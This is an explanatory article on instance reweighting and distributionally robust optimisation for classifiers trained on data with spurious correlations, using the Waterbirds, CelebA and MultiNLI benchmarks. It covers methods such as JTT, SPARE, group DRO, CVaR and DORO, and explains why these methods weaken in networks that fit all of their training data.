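# Instance reweighting and distributionally robust optimisation against dataset bias, and why their effect weakens in overparameterised networks

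## Dataset bias, groups and worst-group accuracy

Instance reweighting and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) are two methods for training a classifier, a model that assigns labels such as "waterbird" to inputs such as photographs, on biased data. Data are biased here when some cue predicts the label in most training examples but fails on a minority of them. Reweighting makes some examples count more than others during training, and DRO minimises the loss under the least favourable distribution in a chosen set. Theory for both methods mostly concerns models too small to fit all of their training data. Large neural networks do fit all of it, and the two methods often have much less effect on them than one would hope.

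A standard example is the task of sorting bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Photographers find gulls mostly over the sea and woodpeckers mostly among trees, so a model can sort nearly all of the pictures by the colour and texture of the background, without using the bird itself. Such a model scores very well on a test set from the same source, but it labels a gull on a forest path as a landbird.

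Besides backgrounds, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, rare words in text and clinical shortcuts in medical data as such cues. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a case in agents that choose between software tools. During training, factual questions carried a formatting cue and usually called for a web search, while mathematical questions called for running code. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web.

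A *core feature* is an input feature that determines the label in every case, such as the shape of the bird. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases of interest. The correlation is real in the training set and spurious only relative to the classifier's purpose, which is to recognise birds wherever they are. A *spurious attribute* is the property that such a feature indicates, here the type of background (water or land).

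Each combination of label and spurious attribute defines a *group*, so two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. The spurious attribute matches the label in the *majority groups* (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land) but not in the *minority groups*.

### Three standard datasets

Much of the research on this problem uses the same three datasets, as set up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

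The researchers made the Waterbirds images by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs, using masks that mark which pixels belong to the bird, and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because the small groups would otherwise have too few images for a reliable accuracy estimate. Even so, the validation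 set that Jo and colleagues describe has only 133 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by three quarters of a percentage point.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious attribute is gender. The training set has 162,770 images: 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women are blond, against 2% of the men. The terms "majority" and "minority" fit this dataset badly, because if blond hair is associated with women and non-blond hair with men, non-blond women count as a minority group even though they are the largest group. Blond men are the only group that is both small and at odds with the correlation, and they are where models usually fail. *DDB* (2025) points out that most blond people in CelebA are women with long hair, so hair length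 also predicts the label, and groups based on gender alone do not separate the two cues.

MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and evidently found negation a convenient way to contradict the premise. But "Nobody was in the shop" follows from "The shop was empty", and a model that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction gets this pair wrong. Three labels and two attribute values make six groups, and Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) list their sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Of the 206,175 training pairs, 14,671 contain a negation word,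 and 11,158 of those are contradictions. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 pairs.

The three shortcuts differ a good deal in how well they predict the label. Guessing from the background alone gets 95% of the Waterbirds training images right. In CelebA, most people of either gender are not blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. This is right 85% of the time, and knowing the gender does not improve it. In MultiNLI, the best rule based only on negation words is right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common label. The shortcut could therefore nearly replace other features in Waterbirds, but can only supplement them in CelebA and MultiNLI.

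### A classifier that uses only the background

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" whenever it is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. On the Waterbirds training set, it classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly. Its *average accuracy*, the share of all examples classified correctly, is therefore 95.0%. It misclassifies the remaining 240 images, which make up the minority groups.

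*Worst-group accuracy* makes the failure visible. It is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{wg}} = \min_{g}\ \Pr(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{group } g).$$

Worst-group error is 100% minus worst-group accuracy. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero. If it identified the background correctly in only 98% of the images in every group, its average accuracy would be 93.2% and its worst-group accuracy would be 2%, because it classifies minority-group images correctly only when it misidentifies the background.

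A classifier that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group makes about 480 mistakes on the same images, twice as many as the classifier that uses only the background. Selecting by average accuracy therefore favours the background classifier, even though it misclassifies a gull in a forest. The bird classifier would have to be right more than 95% of the time to have the higher average accuracy.

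Worst-group accuracy is useful when nobody knows which cases the model will meet, because it guarantees a minimum overall accuracy for every possible mixture of the groups. If the groups occur in proportions $q_g$ and the model has accuracy $a_g$ on each, its overall accuracy is $\sum_g q_g a_g$, which cannot fall below the smallest $a_g$. The guarantee depends on the images within each group staying the same in kind. Jo and colleagues use the term subpopulation shift for a change in the group proportions alone. A new type of background, such as a city street, would fall outside this definition.

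Real networks fall between the two hypothetical classifiers. In slides on the same 2019 work, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues broke down the test errors of an ordinarily trained network by group. The table converts these errors to accuracies and compares them with those of the background-only classifier.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Background-only classifier | Trained network, test set |
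|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 79% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% | 97% |

The trained network uses the bird to some extent, since the background alone could not give it more than 95% average accuracy or any accuracy above zero in the minority groups. But its accuracy drops by 35 points on waterbirds and about 20 on landbirds when the background changes.

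The average in the last row weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which Sagawa and colleagues do because the Waterbirds test set is more balanced than the training set. Weighted by the validation set's proportions instead, the same four accuracies would average about 87%. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports an average test accuracy of 81.08% on Waterbirds and 34.41% for one of the minority groups. Differences in training may account for much of the gap between the two papers' averages, and differences in averaging perhaps for some of it. Averages from different papers are comparable only if they use the same weights, whereas worst-group accuracy does not depend on the group proportions.

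### What training minimises

The usual way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a loss function that measures how badly the model does on that example. Sorting the sum by group shows where the bias enters. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and an average loss of $L_g(\theta)$, the quantity that ERM minimises is

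$$\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

These weights come from the group sizes rather than a deliberate choice. In Waterbirds, the loss on landbirds on land gets a weight of 73%, and the loss on waterbirds on land gets 1.2%. A model can therefore do very badly on waterbirds on land while barely raising its overall loss.

The loss is normally not the error rate itself, because a count of mistakes does not respond to small changes in the parameters and so gives the training algorithm no direction in which to move. Most classifiers use the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. With two classes it takes a simple form. Write the label as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and let the model output a single number $f(x)$, positive for one class and negative for the other. The *margin* is the label times the output, $m = y f(x)$. It is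 positive when the model classifies the example correctly, and larger when it does so by more. The loss is then

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

At a margin of −2 the loss is about 2.13, at zero it is 0.69, at 2 it is 0.13, and at 5 it is below 0.01. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss long after every training example is classified correctly, by increasing margins that are already positive.

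### When a network fits every example

A small model cannot fit every training example, and minimising the average loss can leave its errors concentrated in minority groups, because they contribute little to that average. Modern networks can be *overparameterised*, meaning that they have enough capacity to fit every training example. *Interpolation* is the state in which a model does so, with a training error of zero. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses "overparameterised" more narrowly, for models well beyond the size at which training error reaches zero.

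In the 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. Both networks had already learned from other data, and the researchers trained them further with ERM and ordinary settings until they had practically converged. On all three datasets the accuracy on the training set was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. Test accuracy looked like this:

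| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The Waterbirds network classified all 56 of its training waterbirds on land correctly, but got 40% of new ones wrong. It must have *memorised* many of the 56, meaning that it fitted them through details peculiar to those images, which do not help it classify others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports models that had poor minority-group accuracy on validation and test data but often fitted the same groups perfectly in training. The study also found that choosing settings by overall validation accuracy, on validation data with the same correlation as the training data, led to models that relied strongly on the shortcut.

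If ERM neglects waterbirds on land because they contribute 1.2% of the loss, one can multiply their losses until every group contributes equally. Under that objective, the background-only classifier drops from 95% to 50%, and the bird-based one, still at 90%, is the better of the two. But the network in the table above already classifies every waterbird on land in its training set correctly, and its loss on them is so close to zero that multiplying it by sixty leaves it close to zero. This raises the question of when a weighted loss changes what the model learns as well as the quantity that training minimises.

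## How instance weights are chosen

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, and the classical weights come from an identity about averages. Suppose the training examples follow a distribution $p$, but the model will have to work under another distribution $q$, the *target distribution*. For any quantity $f(x)$, such as the loss on example $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x)\right] = \int f(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \int f(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{q}[f(x)].$$

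The two factors $p(x)$ cancel and leave the average under $q$. An example that is three times as common under the target distribution as in training therefore gets a weight of three. The identity requires $p(x)$ to be positive wherever $q(x)$ is. If the Waterbirds training set contained no waterbirds on land, no weighting could make up for their absence.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces the use of this ratio in training to Shimodaira (2000). Shimodaira's paper deals with *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more or less frequent while the relation between input and label stays the same. Waterbirds is an example, since the bird determines the label on either background. The ratio makes the weighted loss correct on average, but a few very large weights can make it unreliable in a small sample. Shimodaira therefore proposed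 raising the ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM and $\lambda = 1$ gives the full correction, while values in between reduce the noise but add some bias.

A correct estimate of the target loss is only useful if minimising it gives a different model from unweighted training. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, explain when it does, using a straight line fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial. The line cannot pass through all the points, so the weights determine where it makes errors.

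The straight line that best fits $y = x^2$ by squared error for $x$ between 0 and 2 depends on how the points are weighted. If nearly all of the weight lies on points below 1, the best line is about $x - 1/6$, which predicts 1.83 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 4. If nearly all of the weight lies on points above 1, the best line is about $3x - 13/6$, which predicts 3.83 at $x = 2$ but −2.17 at $x = 0$, where the true value is 0. A model that also has a squared term can fit every point exactly, so any set of positive weights gives the same curve.

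### Weights from known groups

When every training example has a group label, the usual target is an equal mixture of the groups. With $m$ groups, each should have probability $1/m$, while its share of the training data is $n_g/n$. The ratio of the two is the *inverse-frequency weight*:

$$w_g = \frac{1/m}{n_g/n} = \frac{n}{m\,n_g}.$$

For Waterbirds, $n/m = 4{,}795/4 = 1{,}198.75$, and dividing this by each group size gives the weights below. The last two columns show the average number of images from each group in a batch of 128, first when the training program draws each image with equal probability, then when it draws each group with equal probability.

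| Group | Training images | Weight | In an ordinary batch | In a group-balanced batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 93.4 | 32 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 28.2 | 32 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 32 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 1.5 | 32 |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reverses the bird types and backgrounds in its table of group sizes, and so wrongly lists the 56 images of waterbirds on land as landbirds on water.

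Waterbirds on water get a weight above 1 even though they are a majority group, because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the dataset. The weights correct both the imbalance between labels and the imbalance between backgrounds within each label. They also make the loss noisier, because a quarter of the weighted average depends on 56 images. If individual losses vary equally in every group, the weighted average over all 4,795 images is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 650.

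There are two ways to apply the weights. *Loss weighting* draws ordinary batches and multiplies each loss by $w_g$. *Group-balanced sampling* picks a group uniformly at random, then an image from that group. On average, both move the parameters in the same direction, but their individual steps differ considerably. About 22% of ordinary batches of 128 images contain no waterbird on land, and when one does appear, its loss is multiplied by about 21. Group-balanced sampling avoids these jumps by repeating images. In 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times on average, while about 71% of the landbirds on land never appear.

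Sagawa and colleagues used group-balanced sampling because earlier work had found it more effective than similar methods. They chose the training length and the strength of regularisation (which keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely) that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Balanced sampling then raised worst-group test accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%. The researchers suspect that the weighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. This is plausible because three of the six groups contain a negation word, and equal group weights give those three half the weight in the loss although they make up only 7% of the sentence pairs.

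### Weights from a model of the bias

Group labels are expensive, and some shortcuts do not divide the data neatly into groups. If researchers still know what the shortcut is, they can train a *bias-only model*, which receives only the suspect information. In natural language inference, for example, it could receive the hypothesis without the premise. Any correct predictions it makes do not come from doing the task properly.

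Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used such a model to weight each example by

$$w_i = 1 - p_b(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_b(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. An example that it classifies correctly with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.05, and an example that it gets badly wrong keeps nearly its full weight.

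The importance-weighting identity gives a different formula, with weights proportional to $1/p_b(y_i \mid x_i)$, if the target is a distribution in which the shortcut carries no information about the label and all labels are equally common. The difference shows up in two synthetic datasets that Clark and colleagues made from MultiNLI by adding a token ("0", "1" or "2") to the start of each hypothesis.

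In the first dataset, the token matches the correct label, one of three, in 80% of examples. A well-fitted bias-only model gives the label the token indicates a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Examples where the token matches the correct label then get a weight of 0.2, and the rest get 0.9. Weighting lowers the share of matching tokens from 80% to 47%, which is still above the 33% of an uninformative token. In the second dataset, the token matches the correct label in only 3% of examples, so it nearly always rules out one label. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 in almost every example, so almost every weight is also about 0.5. Weighting raises the share of matching tokens only from 3% to 5.5%, and the token still nearly always rules out one label. Clark and colleagues found that reweighting did poorly on the second dataset for this reason,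 and they conclude that reweighting methods need at least a small number of examples without the bias.

Their main proposal uses the same bias-only model differently. In *product-of-experts* training, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p_b(y \mid x).$$

The loss applies to this combined prediction, but training adjusts only the main model, which is used alone at test time. At the start of training, the effect closely resembles reweighting. Suppose the main model still gives every label equal probability. When the token in the first dataset matches the label, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.8, so the loss is small and pushes the main model only weakly. When the token is wrong, that probability is 0.1 and the push is 4.5 times as strong, which is also the ratio of the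 weights 0.9 and 0.2.

The methods diverge later. Under reweighting, a model can still lower its loss by using whatever correlation remains in the weighted data. In the product, the bias-only model already supplies the shortcut's predictions, so the main model cannot lower the loss by learning them again. This holds exactly if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label and all labels are equally common. The correct probability of a label is then proportional to its probability given the shortcut times its probability given the rest of the input, and the main model only has to learn the second.

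When the independence fails, the main model can overcorrect. Clark and colleagues built a third dataset in which a second token, hidden from the bias-only model, marked whether the first token was reliable. On examples where the first token was random, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only prediction and assigned a probability of 22.5%, instead of 33%, to the label that the first token indicated. The learned-mixin variant, which also learns how much to rely on the bias-only prediction for each input, assigned 34.5%.

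The researchers report that their ensembles did better than ordinary training on all five tasks. The gain was 12 points in visual question answering, on a test set where the usual answer to each type of question differs from the training data. They also report gains on HANS, a test set for natural language inference in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, often with a different meaning. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". One variant adds a penalty to stop the learned-mixin from ignoring the bias-only model. The researchers chose one of this variant's settings using the test data, so its results are probably somewhat optimistic.

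### Weights from a network's own mistakes

If nobody knows the shortcut, a researcher can try to find it from the mistakes of an ordinary network. Networks tend to learn simple cues first, so the examples they get wrong early in training should mostly be those in which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

*Learning from Failure*, a 2020 method by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Just Train Twice*. The first network is biased on purpose. Its loss is the *generalised cross-entropy*

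$$\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p_B(y \mid x)^{\,r}}{r}, \qquad 0 < r < 1,$$

where $p_B(y \mid x)$ is its probability for the correct label. Differentiating shows that each example's influence equals its influence under ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $p_B(y \mid x)^{r}$. With $r = 0.5$, an example at 90% probability keeps 95% of its influence, and one at 10% keeps 32%. The network thus concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with weights that compare the two networks' losses:

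$$w(x, y) = \frac{\ell_B(x,y)}{\ell_B(x,y) + \ell_D(x,y)},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the cross-entropy of the biased network and $\ell_D$ that of the second. If the biased network gives a gull at sea 95% and the second network gives it 70%, the weight is 0.13. If they give a gull in a forest 10% and 40%, the weight is 0.72. Both networks keep learning, so the weights change throughout training.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, is simpler:

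1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, the *error set*.
3. Train a new network on the full dataset, with each example from the error set repeated $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times.

The first network must stop training early, because a network that fits every training example has an empty error set. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs and worse when it was shorter or longer. Keeping the error set fixed also helped. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every ten epochs from the second network's current mistakes, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.1%.

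SPARE ("separate early and resample") uses the network's outputs from even earlier in training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that, in a two-layer network, a spurious feature's contribution to the output at first grows in proportion to its squared magnitude times the difference between the two classes in the number of examples with that feature. For land backgrounds in Waterbirds, this difference is 3,498 − 56 = 3,442. The outputs for majority examples soon move towards the correct label and those for minority examples move away from it, so the outputs within each class separate into clusters.

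SPARE trains a network for a few epochs (one or two if it starts from a pretrained network), then clusters the examples in each class by the network's outputs. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard measure of how well they separate. In a second stage, it samples each training example with a probability proportional to $(1/\text{cluster size})^{\lambda}$, using the same measure to set $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 1$ and the clusters match the groups, this is equivalent to inverse-frequency weighting within each class.

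The table gives the worst-group accuracies reported by Liu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. The last row shows balanced sampling with the true group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds (Liu) | Waterbirds (Yang) | CelebA (Liu) | CelebA (Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 62.6% | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | – | 77.2% | – |
| JTT | 86.7% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 81.5% |
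| SPARE | – | 91.6% | – | 90.3% |
| True groups, balanced | – | 86.3% | – | 85.0% |

JTT improved accuracy in the worst group but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

Surprisingly, inferred groups gave better results than true ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because inferred groups can be more informative than the official labels. The way SPARE sets the sampling probabilities also matters. When Yang and colleagues kept SPARE's clusters for Waterbirds but replaced its sampling with JTT's method of repeating examples, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, about the same as with the true groups.

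### Do early mistakes mark minority examples?

Liu and colleagues compared JTT's error sets with the true groups. On Waterbirds, their figures imply an error set of about 260 images. It includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but only about 70 of the 184 landbirds on water. About 135 images, more than half of the set, show waterbirds on water, where the background shortcut gives the right label. The network presumably misclassified these because waterbirds are rare in the training data.

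These apparent mistakes are useful. When the researchers removed all waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead swapped every image in the set for a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed (86.0%). So it hardly matters which images JTT selects, as long as the groups appear in the right proportions. JTT seems to work more by roughly weighting groups and classes than by detecting particular difficult images. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut is weak, the selection is much rougher. The error set covers about 30% of the training data, and only 2.2% of the set belongs to the worst group.

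Mislabelled examples are a more serious problem for this approach, because even a network that has learned the right features will get them wrong. If 1% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random, about 35 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird". Neither the bird nor the background matches this label, so nearly all of these images would enter JTT's error set, and JTT would repeat them along with the real waterbirds on land. Using known groups would not solve the problem. The mislabelled images would make up almost 40% of the group "waterbirds on land", and inverse-frequency weights would give them about 10% of the total loss although they are only 0.7% of the data.

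A dataset can also contain more than one shortcut. UrbanCars consists of pictures of cars labelled as urban or country, in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, correlate with the label. Yang and colleagues tested JTT on it with a first stage of one epoch and of two. With one epoch, accuracy fell by 8 points when the background contradicted the label and by 13 when the object did. With two, it fell by 23 and 5 points respectively. JTT had reduced the model's reliance on one shortcut and increased its reliance on the other. With SPARE, accuracy fell by 5 and 3 points.

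*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) looks for subgroups without weighting examples. Its classifier learns several different reference points, called prototypes, for each class. One waterbird prototype groups small, rounded diving birds, often in front of bamboo, while another groups standing gulls on all sorts of backgrounds. These subgroups follow shape and posture as much as background, which suggests that four groups are a fairly coarse description of even this simple dataset.

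None of these methods needs group labels for the training data, but most need them for the validation data, to decide when to stop the first stage and how large to make the weights. When Liu and colleagues instead tuned the methods for average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure's worst-group accuracy fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. All four results are lower than those of plain ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy.

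A small number of labels can be enough. JTT did as well with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, as with the whole set, though it dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth. A tenth of the set has only about 13 waterbirds on land, so a single image changes the measured accuracy for that group by nearly 8 points, and the good result may be partly luck. For SPARE, Yang and colleagues used validation groups to choose the clustering epoch on the benchmarks. Restricted ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, has no known groups, so there they inspected the clusters from a few early epochs themselves. They found that the network associated green leaves with insects, and SPARE raised accuracy on the minority of frog pictures from 80.8% to 92.3%. This required no group labels, but someone had to recognise the shortcut by eye.

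Careful tuning alone explains much of JTT's apparent gain. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and selected the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Across the three standard datasets and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1% for JTT and 73.5% for ERM. Sampling to balance only the classes, which uses just the ordinary training labels, reached 76.2%.

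## Distributionally robust optimisation and group DRO

Inverse-frequency weights suit one target distribution, an equal mixture of the groups. If nobody knows which mixture the model will meet, there is no single target to aim for. DRO replaces the target with a set of distributions and minimises the loss under the least favourable one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right].$$

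The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the *uncertainty set*, or ambiguity set in some papers. For given parameters $\theta$, the inner part of the formula is the highest average loss that any distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ can produce. The outer part minimises this loss over $\theta$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, DRO is ERM, and if it contains only a single target distribution, DRO is importance weighting. A larger set covers more kinds of test data, but training may then lower accuracy on likely distributions to protect against some that will never occur.

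### Balls around the training distribution

Without group labels, the uncertainty set is usually a ball containing every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution $P$. The distance is typically an *f-divergence*, which measures how far the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities departs from 1. An f-divergence ball around a finite training set contains only reweighted versions of that set, so this kind of DRO reweights the training examples according to the model's current losses.

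The simplest case is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which allows any weights between 0 and $1/\alpha$ that average 1. The worst choice puts the maximum weight on the examples with the highest losses and none on the rest, so CVaR is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses. Suppose eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1.0 and one of 3.0. The ordinary average is 0.48. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the two worst examples each get a weight of 5, and CVaR is 2.0.

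CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. As Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) explain in *DORO*, it is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, even if nobody has labelled the group. On Waterbirds, for example, the average loss on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land can't exceed the average loss on the 56 training images with the highest loss.

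*Chi-square DRO* limits the weights less abruptly. If $w(z)$ is the weight of example $z$, the ball contains all weightings with $\mathbb{E}_P[(w(z)-1)^2] \le r$. The highest average loss within it is

$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+r}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} + \eta\right\},$$

where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it does not. Examples below the threshold get no weight. Above it, the weight grows in proportion to the excess. With a threshold of 0.5, the example with a loss of 3.0 would get five times the weight of the one with a loss of 1.0, whereas CVaR weights them equally. In practice one can treat $\eta$ as a setting to tune and minimise the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$ by gradient descent.

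Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed chi-square DRO for services that do not know which groups their users belong to. They were concerned about a feedback loop. If a speech recogniser makes more mistakes on a minority accent, some of those speakers stop using it, and the next version has even less of their speech to learn from. The researchers simulated this with two groups that started at the same size and a linear classifier retrained every round. Under ERM, one group shrank and in most runs rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds, whereas under DRO accuracy stayed at about 80%.

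They also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, which earlier research had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 people to copy out tweets in one of the dialects using one of the systems, then answer a survey. They used the answers to simulate how the user base would develop. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other dialect. The retention figures are based on what participants said they would do, and the researchers assigned the dialects, so the result shows more about the text than about the people who write it.

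The guarantee for unknown groups requires a large enough ball. Hashimoto and colleagues set $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is more than necessary when groups are small. The weights that single out a group never exceed $1/\alpha$ and average 1, so the average of their squares is at most $1/\alpha$, and $r = 1/\alpha - 1$ is enough. For waterbirds on land, the smaller radius is about 85 and the larger one about 7,160. Putting all the weight on one of the 4,795 training images requires a radius of only 4,794. With the larger radius, the ball therefore contains every weighting of the training set, and DRO minimises the highest loss on any single image.

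### Outliers

The training image with the highest loss may well be mislabelled. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether a method can protect unknown groups while resisting outliers, since both have high losses.

Zhai and colleagues examined the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. A small network trained with CVaR or chi-square DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than one trained with ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated widely during training. The researchers then trained a network with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO performed well and was stable.

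This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the procedure removed a fifth of the data, specifically the kind of examples that DRO emphasises, and some of these were presumably difficult but correctly labelled. In a more convincing second test, flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned dataset hardly affected ERM but made both DRO methods much less accurate and less stable.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), assumes that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data are outliers. At each step, it drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples in the batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. In the ten-example dataset, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ removes the example with a loss of 3.0, and CVaR falls from 2.0 to 0.6. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO was more accurate and more stable than plain DRO on COMPAS, CelebA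 and CivilComments.

But a mislabelled landbird and a genuine waterbird in a forest can both have a high loss. On Waterbirds, an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2% is enough to discard as many images as there are waterbirds on land. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee, and that its rule for dropping examples can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

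### When DRO gives the same classifier as ERM

DRO over an f-divergence ball can also fail on clean data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that when it minimises the error rate itself, it ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM, as long as their worst-case error is below 100%.

The reason is easy to see with CVaR. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples contains as many of the mistakes as will fit. A classifier with error rate $e$ therefore has a worst-case error of $e/\alpha$, or 100% if $e$ is larger than $\alpha$, regardless of how the mistakes are distributed across groups. The hypothetical Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background is wrong 5% of the time, so its worst-case error at $\alpha = 10\%$ is 50%. The one that uses only the bird is wrong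 10% of the time in every group, so its worst-case error is 100%. DRO therefore selects the background classifier, even though it misclassifies every minority example.

Training normally uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, for which the results need further conditions. Hu and colleagues first assume that the training distribution is known exactly and that the model can represent any function. DRO with common classification losses then makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution.

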